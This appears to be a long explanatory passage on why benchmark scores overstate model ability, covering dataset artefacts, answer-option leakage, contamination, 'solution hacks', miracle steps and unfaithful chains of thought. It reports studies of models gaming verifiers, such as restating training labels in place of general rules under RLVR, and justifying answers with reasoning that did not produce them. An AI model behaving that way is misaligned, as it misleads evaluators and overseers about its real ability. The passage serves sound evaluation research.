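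A solver can also learn to hedge based on a question's topic, such as whenever it mentions something obscure, regardless of how confident it is in its answer. A tester can check for this by comparing equally obscure questions and seeing whether the solver hedges mainly on those where its answers differ across repeated attempts.

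## Shortcuts through dataset artefacts

A solver can be right, and as confident as it should be, without doing the reasoning the question calls for. In the earlier multiple-choice example, it could always pick the third option, which was right nine times in ten. Few real datasets have such a crude pattern, but many contain a *dataset artefact*, an accidental pattern that predicts the right answer. Artefacts often come from the habits of the people or models that write the questions.

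### How writers' habits give answers away

Researchers documented this in 2018 in datasets for *natural language inference*. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Their instructions gave an example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction.

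Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers relied on a few quick strategies. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences they added a purpose or a cause, and for contradictions they often added a word like "nobody" or "never". A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tried the same approach on ten datasets and significantly beat that baseline on six.

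The classifier shows that the cues exist, but not that models which read both sentences use them. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. Reliance on artefacts would produce such a gap, although the first set may also be easier in other ways.

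Deleting suspicious items can create new artefacts. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts that the label is entailment or neutral. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in sentences written by language models, and a classifier trained on one model's sentences also did well on other models' sentences.

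### Why the score looks the same

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves.

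Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test items, so an artefact is equally common in both. Suppose the artefact is a cue that points to the right answer in 90% of items. A solver that follows the cue scores 90%, and so does a solver that reasons correctly 90% of the time. Adding test items from the same source makes both scores more precise but doesn't distinguish the solvers. On items where the cue points to a wrong answer, the cue-follower would score 0%, while the other solver would still score about 90%.

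McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test of this kind, called HANS. They suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors". In the training set of MultiNLI, another inference dataset, 2,158 items support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the items it applies to.

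Half of the items in HANS contradict this rule or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its ordinary test, but in most cases scored below 10% on the HANS items that contradict the rules. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the far lower scores suggest that the models were following the rules. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem, but a developer can do this only for a rule that someone already suspects.

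### What the options give away

Current models are far stronger, but multiple-choice tests still give them cues. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using several question formats. In one, the model saw the question and the options before reasoning. In another, it saw only the question and wrote its own answer. In a third, it saw only the options. In a fourth, it reasoned about the question and then chose from the options.

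All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they wrote their own answers. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. A solver that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 70% on average. If it scores 90%, Raman and colleagues count only the extra 20 points as exploitation of the options. Nearly every model still did better with the options after a correction for guessing.

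A solver might also work out a slightly wrong answer and then pick the closest option. Among reasoning models, this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a model was right with the options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain some of the others, because the program that graded the free answers could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

Multiple-choice scores reflected free-text performance well when models reasoned only before seeing the options and then had to answer with a single letter. But this format doesn't suit reasoning models, which reason again once they see the options.

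Two common fixes also fell short:

- **"None of the above".** In a quarter of the four-option questions, this option replaced the right answer, and in the others it replaced a wrong one. When models saw only the options, the lead of reasoning models over other models shrank from 12.63 to 5.29 points. But reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick, so part of the change may come from that suspicion.
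- **More and harder options.** MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, with ten options instead of four. Reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from MMLU's, after adjusting for the number of options.

The wrong option a model chooses is also often misleading about the mistake it made, according to the ICML 2026 summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*.

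Newer models show a similar gap. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the answer options and 50.9% without. Random guessing on the questions the models missed without options would raise 50.9% to about 63%, which leaves roughly 19 points of the gap unexplained. However, some of the questions make little sense without options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular molar, when many statements about it are true.

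### Hiding the question

The simplest way to look for artefacts is to remove part of the input that the task should require. For a multiple-choice test, the tester hides the question, asks the solver to choose from the options alone, and compares its accuracy with chance. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 such comparisons. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) report in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, when it saw only the answer options.

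A tester can also train a classifier on the answer options alone to find out how much they reveal. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The trained model reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to recognise. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so the options held more information than it normally used.

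If a solver scores above chance when it sees only the answer options, the options leak information, but the result doesn't show how much the solver gains from the leak when it also sees the question. Suppose a solver scores 80% on four-option questions and 45% from the options alone, which is 20 points above chance. The options might give away the answer to about 27 of every 100 questions and reveal nothing about the other 73. With only the options, the solver would get those 27 right and correctly guess about 18 of the rest, which makes 45. Solvers that rely on the leak to very different degrees when they see the full questions could all produce these two scores.

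| Solver | Question and options | Options only | After the cue moves to a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasons whenever it can see the question | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| follows the cue wherever there is one | 80% | 45% | 53% |

The second solver answers 27 questions correctly from the cue and 53 by reasoning. The number of right answers that come from the cue can therefore range from 0 to 27, and the two solvers differ only in the last column. Chandak and colleagues likewise note that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can also see the question.

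*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses a complementary control that pairs each question with the options from a different question. Accuracy should fall to chance if the model relies on the question, but stay above chance if it recognises right answers by their style.

### When using the options is legitimate

Models can also use real knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues examined 180 reasoning traces from three models given only the answer options from ARC. Some traces used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question probably was. When they guessed a question, it matched the original in meaning in 83% of cases where they chose the right option and 9% of cases where they chose a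 wrong one. The traces may not fully reflect how the models chose, although they passed three standard checks.

Ruling out options is also a normal exam skill. Suppose the divisibility problem from earlier comes with the options 121, 301, 420 and 721. A solver can test all four, find that 301 and 721 meet the conditions, and choose the smaller. This uses real arithmetic but doesn't show that no smaller number works. That is acceptable if the test is about understanding remainders, but a shortcut if it is about finding the number from scratch.

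### Matching answers instead of offering options

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. In *answer matching*, the solver sees only the question and writes an answer, and an LLM judge compares it with a reference answer. They measured this method's agreement with correct grading on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Grading method on difficult MATH problems | Agreement with correct grading |
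|---|---|
| multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against a reference answer | 0.98 |
| a 1.7-billion-parameter model matching against a reference answer | 0.97 |

About 85% of the errors from multiple choice were false acceptances, in which the solver chose the right option but could not produce the answer on its own. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models scored over 20 points lower with answer matching than with multiple choice, and some models' rankings changed.

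Answer matching needs questions with one clear answer, so Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they reviewed, mostly outside science and mathematics. They didn't test solvers that try to fool the matcher, and the empty replies described earlier fooled several judges that had a reference answer. Even a perfect matcher checks only the answer, which a solver may have found by guessing or by numerical search.

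### Changing the problem

To find out whether a solver relies on a cue, a tester can change the cue and leave the rest of the problem alone. For a position cue, the tester asks each four-option question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A solver that always picks the third option will be right exactly once. Shuffling can't reveal a cue in the wording, because the wording moves with the option.

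Changing a question's wording can reveal that a model relied on a shortcut. One question from Balepur and colleagues asked which item demonstrates an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the options without the question and correctly chose the engine, because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

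The tester can also change the facts so that a different answer becomes correct. If the divisibility problem asks for a multiple of 11 instead of 7, the answer changes from 301 to 121. A solver that repeats a memorised 301 will be wrong. Reaching 121 takes three candidates instead of six, so greater difficulty can't explain the error.

Alternatively, the tester can restate the problem in an equivalent form, so that sound reasoning still works but the shortcut doesn't. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) calls this isomorphic perturbation testing. Its tasks describe trains and ask for a general rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a proper answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to state "train 0 goes east", which isn't a general rule.

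A verifier that only checks the labels of the given trains accepts both answers, much as a weak test suite accepts a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. Helff and colleagues therefore rename the trains and cars, keep their colours and other properties, and check the same answer again. The general rule still passes, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train now has that name. The test needs only the solver's answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

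| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a general rule | Shortcuts on those 250 tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, the simpler verifier would score GPT-5 nano at about 77% instead of 3%. Some shortcuts from the larger GPT-5 were also harder to spot. GPT-5 wrote one answer as a general rule, but its conditions just listed the names of individual cars.

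Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because no model trained without it took any. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts despite having had RLVR. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the simpler verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. Shortcuts emerged about halfway through training in the first copy and did not emerge in the second.

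Renaming cannot detect shortcuts based on other coincidences in the data, because it preserves them. If all the eastbound trains happen to have a short car, a rule based on short cars will pass both checks even if the intended rule is about colour. Only testing the rule on new trains that break the coincidence would expose the shortcut.

### Memorised test items

A solver may not need a cue if it saw the question and its answer in training. This is called *contamination*. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that training text can contain an exact copy of a test item, a paraphrase, the source document or an online discussion of the test. Paraphrases can raise scores without showing up in a search for matching text. A model with web access can also find the answer during the test. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when they lost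 access to a site that held test data.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. One common test gives the model the start of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems.

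Anand found that this test can raise false alarms when little text is left to complete. With 80% of the problem visible, seven models exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from a 2026 competition held after all seven were released. Such problems often end with a short request like "Find m+n", which a model can guess. With 40% or 60% visible, the models completed none exactly.

The test can also miss contamination. Models fine-tuned from versions of Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall beyond what unrelated models could guess, though they may still benefit from what the original models had memorised.

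Another test hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied tests of this type to 513 MMLU questions and flagged an average of 72.5% as memorised across six models. That figure is probably too high, because a model can sometimes infer the missing text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found much lower rates on newly written questions, but suggests that patterns in some of these questions helped models guess the hidden option.

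A model that has memorised a test item may not use that memory to answer it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments with test items deliberately added to the training data. Larger models, and models trained on an item more often, were better at turning what they had memorised into higher scores.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to link memory to accuracy by asking models to reconstruct medical questions from their options. The two best models reconstructed about 26% of them. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. If memory caused the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct 26% of the questions. The true effect could be smaller, because some questions may be easier both to reconstruct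 and to answer, and because models can infer a question from its options, as Balepur and colleagues found. It could also be larger, because a model may have memorised the answer to a question that it can't reconstruct.

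## Right answers reached by invalid routes

A solver that remembers or guesses an answer still has to write a solution to go with it. On hard problems, the solution often reveals the shortcut, for example when a decisive formula appears without derivation. Ren and colleagues had experts and language models read the full solutions. They call a right answer reached by an invalid shortcut a *solution hack*.

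### What counts as a hack

A solution is a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the problem should test with a method experts would not accept there. To decide, Ren and colleagues ask whether the shortcut replaces a step the problem targets and not just an incidental value, whether it bypasses the ability under test or is a legitimate way of using it, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer.

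The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. In the earlier divisibility problem, a solver that tries 7, 14, 21 and so on in order rules out every smaller number before it reaches 301, the 43rd multiple. A solver that remembers 301 and only confirms the six divisions hasn't shown that 301 is the smallest answer. In a similar chemistry case from Ren and colleagues, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked only that compound. Two more divisions would have excluded the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%).

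They sort hacks into five strategies and a remainder. The table gives each strategy's share of the flagged solutions in each subject.

| Strategy | Example | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numerical search | closing in on a root with trial values instead of deriving it | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| enumeration | trying candidates and stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
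| pattern guessing | inferring a general formula from the first six terms of a sequence | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| formula guessing | recalling that a certain elastic rope hangs in a parabola | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| answer guessing | naming a compound and checking one fact about it | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| other | dropping a stated condition and solving the easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

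These shares are rough. An expert and an early version of the detector both classified 67 solutions as hacks, but they assigned the same strategy to only 48% of them.

This kind of audit finds right answers reached illegitimately. Naboulsi contrasts it with ordinary scoring, which finds wrong answers, and with a citation check, which finds references to sources that don't exist.

### When a search is good mathematics

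Ren and colleagues' leading example is open to dispute. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a local search replaced "the intended number-theoretic derivation", but they don't describe that derivation.

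The method is mathematically sound. Six numbers with a given product must lie on both sides of its sixth root, so the search starts in the right place. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a run of six primes that multiplies to the given number is the only possible answer. Matching the product is therefore a complete proof, although Ren and colleagues object that the model verified nothing else. The solution passes the test of support, provided the model actually did the arithmetic. Whether it passes the other two tests depends on what the examiner wanted to assess. If the aim was to see whether a solver can find the primes, the solution deserves full marks.

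The label "hack" therefore covers two different complaints. In the thallium case, the reasoning doesn't establish the answer, which is a fault whatever the examiner had in mind. The complaint in the six-primes case is that the problem didn't require a particular skill, which doesn't matter to someone who only needs the six primes, because the reasoning still establishes the answer.

Disputes of the second kind probably affect a minority of the flags. Numerical search and enumeration together make up about 11% of the flagged solutions in the table, and some of those searches were incomplete and so proved nothing. The examiner's aim also matters for questions that test knowledge. Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on such questions, and it flagged 75.5% of the solutions because these questions are meant to be answered from memory. They advise against using the audit on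 such subjects.

### Rates by difficulty and by model

The detector is a panel of three language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Each model reads the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the panel decides by majority vote. No model votes on its own solutions, so in those cases the other two must agree.

The panel flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems (mostly from textbooks), 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the definition covers only those that led to right answers.

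Part of the rise comes from the choice of models. The figure for the easy problems comes from strong models, while the figures for the two harder levels include weak ones such as GPT-4.1. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates across the three levels were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Their overall rate of 33.2% for the two harder levels matches the average for the six models they tested first, but the average for all eleven is about 29%.

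Grading with an answer key overrates a model more when a larger share of its right answers are hacks. That share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across the eleven models, seven of which appear below.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
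| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads on right answers, but Kimi-K3 leads once flagged answers are removed. Gemini's 8.2% probably makes it look better than it is, because Gemini is on the panel. Flagging one of its answers required the votes of both other panelists, while flagging one of Kimi-K3's required only two votes out of three.

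The shortcut rate depends on more than difficulty. PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, had a rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in HLE, possibly because PHYBench asks for symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. Newer models don't always take fewer shortcuts. When the same outside judge assessed the whole Claude Opus family, the rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

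### How often a flag is right

To test the detector, Ren and colleagues asked 21 experts with doctorates to label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts didn't know which model had written a solution or whether an earlier detector had flagged it. The published error counts cover 293 of the solutions.

| | Detector flagged it | Detector passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
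| Expert called it a hack | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Expert called it clean | 32 | 158 | 190 |
| Total | 95 | 198 | 293 |

The detector agreed with the experts on 221 solutions (75%), but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65%. It found 61% of the hacks and flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Of its 95 flags, 63 (about 66%) were right, and the other 32 were on solutions that the experts had accepted.

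The detector found 76% of the hacks in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Many of its errors arose because it judged whether a text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the solver had done the work. An earlier version of the detector passed a solution in which the solver claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

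The experts' labels are also uncertain. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. About 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or could not be solved as stated.

The 66% figure depends on the share of solutions that were hacks, which was 35% in this set. With the same two error rates, about 48% of the detector's flags would be right if only 20% of solutions were hacks, and 78% if half were.

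The detector's error rates must also be different on easy problems. It flagged 13 of 603 easy solutions, whereas a false-alarm rate of 17% would have produced about 100 flags even if no solver had taken a shortcut. The false-alarm rate on easy problems can hardly be above 2%, presumably because a short, correct derivation is easy to recognise. But hacks may also be rare on these problems, and no expert labelled the solutions, so the 13 flags could all be correct or all be false alarms. Assuming the detector still finds 61% of hacks, it would flag about 2.2% of solutions in each row below.

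| Solutions that are hacks | Clean solutions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 14% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 83% |

Ren and colleagues take the detector's low flag rate on easy problems as a sign that it doesn't flag indiscriminately. The low rate is good evidence for that, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to believe a particular flag on an easy problem.

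They also describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the detector missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. That comparison again depends on the share of solutions that are hacks. With the same error rates, the detector would overcount if that share were below about 30%. Their better argument is based on how they chose the sample. They included 107 solutions that an earlier detector had flagged and 193 that it had passed, and experts called about 21% of the passed ones hacks. The earlier detector passed most solutions in the full collection, so it missed many hacks there. Correcting for this raised the estimates for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 13% to about 22% in physics. The chemistry estimate rose from 21% to 38%, but that correction is weak because the earlier detector agreed with the experts in chemistry barely more often than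 chance.

### Telling the solver not to take shortcuts

If a solver can do the reasoning but takes a quicker route, forbidding the shortcut should lead it to a proper derivation. If it can't do the reasoning, its score should fall. Ren and colleagues tested this with four prompts on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using problems from competitions and HLE. Each prompt let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, they argue, a model may hide its shortcut.

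| Prompt | Right | Right and not flagged | All solutions flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| explains the grading rule and allows complete searches | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| lists the forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| demands proof that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| makes the model commit to a method in advance | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

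The strictest prompt cut accuracy by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems. Flagged answers accounted for 4.8 points of the loss, and answers that the detector would have accepted accounted for the other 3.4. These figures only partly support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that most of the lost score had never reflected real ability. In physics, the strictest prompt reduced the share of right, unflagged answers from 26.7% to 20.9%, so it made the models abstain on problems they could solve.

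The prompt that explained the grading rule did better. It lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and barely changed the share of answers that were correct and unflagged. On competition mathematics, asking for a proof raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that some solvers had been taking shortcuts on problems they could have solved without them.

The fall in flags may overstate the improvement. The researchers built the prompts and the detector from the same expert labels, so each prompt describes fairly precisely what the detector flags. A solver could respond by writing solutions that merely look more like derivations. To rule that out, experts would need to label the solutions written under these prompts.

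### Steps that come from nowhere

A shortcut is easiest to see when a solution suddenly contains the right expression after repeated failed attempts. Mang, Chen and colleagues call such a jump a *miracle step* in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). In their main example, a model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that led to contradictions, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

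Researchers studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training that rewarded only right final answers. They found six kinds of flaw in the reasoning behind its right answers, including miracle steps, generalising from a few cases, dividing by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero, and numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. For problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. Some of the problems come from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, where 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. So the model had access to the answer before it wrote a derivation. The researchers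 think it had probably memorised many of these answers, but they say the evidence is only correlational.

Stronger models also sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning. One test used 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model had rested on faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, with faulty reasoning in 4, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, with faulty reasoning in 12. Because the questions were chosen for this problem, the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

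To address this, they trained a reward model that reads the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero, and the reward model scored each solution against the list from 0 to 10. They then trained one copy of the solver on these scores and another on right answers alone. The answer-trained copy produced 175 miracle steps, compared with 50 for the criteria-trained copy. On the 2024 AIME, the answer-trained copy reached a right answer by sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of problems, compared with 62.6% for the criteria-trained copy. If only the final answers had been checked, the figures would have been about 58% and 84%.

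Gemini wrote the criteria and also judged which solutions were sound. This could bias the results towards the new method, although a comparison with human judgements found no such bias. The reward model also makes mistakes, and 17.6% of the correct answers to which it gave full marks still relied on faulty reasoning.

### Illogical steps in competition proofs

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that a solver presents as proper reasoning. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, after removing problems with easily guessed answers. A language model then answered eight questions about every important step in each solution that reached the right answer, including whether the step was obviously invalid and whether the solver later acknowledged it. One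 researcher reviewed every step that met all the criteria.

One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer, n = 1, but it tried only one combination of numbers for n = 2. When that failed, it claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n ≥ 2.

| Model | Right answers | With a confirmed illogical shortcut | Share |
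|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

Arcuschin and colleagues report that 8.70% of Qwen 72B's right answers and 2.44% of QwQ 32B's involved shortcuts, but they divided each model's number of shortcuts by the other model's number of right answers. The table gives the corrected shares, which strengthen their main finding that models trained to reason at length take fewer such shortcuts.

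When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate conversation, it marked an illogical step in all 13 confirmed cases. But it also marked an illogical step in 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its verdicts are poor evidence that it recognised these errors.

Shortcuts of this kind often lead to wrong answers. The researchers had the model solve the 13 problems again, twice each. It took illogical shortcuts in 17 of the 26 attempts. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, so checking against an answer key would catch the other 12.

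### A key can distract the person or model that checks the steps

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge checks reasoning better when it also has the correct answer. The test used 237 solutions to physics questions from HLE, in which physicists and language models had located the first false step, if there was one. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. Some of those steps may have been harmless, because the labels mark the first false statement whether or not the answer depends on it.

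Eight language models then judged the solutions with and without access to the correct answer. Access raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right, the share fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. Having the correct answer helped the judges identify wrong conclusions but did not help them check the arguments.

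Next the researchers gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the judges placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge with a key can therefore appear to have found a specific mistake when it has only detected that two answers differ. Ren and colleagues' detector avoids this problem because it never receives the correct answer.

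Looking for false steps is also a poor way to find shortcuts, because a competent search contains none. Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It flagged 85% of the hacks but also 53% of the clean solutions, mostly for small slips that didn't matter to the audit. They report that about 42% of its flags were right, although the other figures imply about 60%. Either figure is poor, because nearly half of the solutions were hacks and flagging at random would be right that often.

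### Reasons that change with the question

A solution may have no visible fault and still not show why the model gave its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for this by asking the same question in two directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no. Its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

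An answer key marks the first reply right and the second wrong. Only comparing the two replies shows that the right one may have come from the same tendency to answer "no" as the wrong one, with the hemispheres added as justification.

The researchers asked 15 leading models of the time each question in 4,834 such pairs ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question far more accurately than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers filtered out more of the ambiguous questions.

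Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that a different wording leads the model to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the typical model changed its facts, for example by giving a film two release dates, but kept the same line of argument. In about 18% it kept the facts and changed the argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates answer and reasoning more forcibly, with a method called MATCHA. The model must answer before it gives its reasoning. MATCHA then searches for small changes to the question, such as inserting stray words, that spoil the reasoning but leave the answer right. In one example, the model had to add 9, 5 and 2 balloons. After the changes, it still answered 16, but its reasoning counted two extra balloons and arrived at 18.

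On average across three question sets, stray words produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases, depending on the model. Changes to the model's internal representation of the question did so in 5.8% to 15.2%. A justification written after an answer can therefore be worthless as evidence for it. The results are weaker evidence about solvers that reason first, because their reasoning can contribute to the answer. The models were also small, and GPT-3.5, a weak judge by current standards, decided whether the reasoning was wrong. On one of the sets, inserting words at random succeeded in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method, so much of the effect could be achieved without a careful attack.

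### A right result with a wrong explanation

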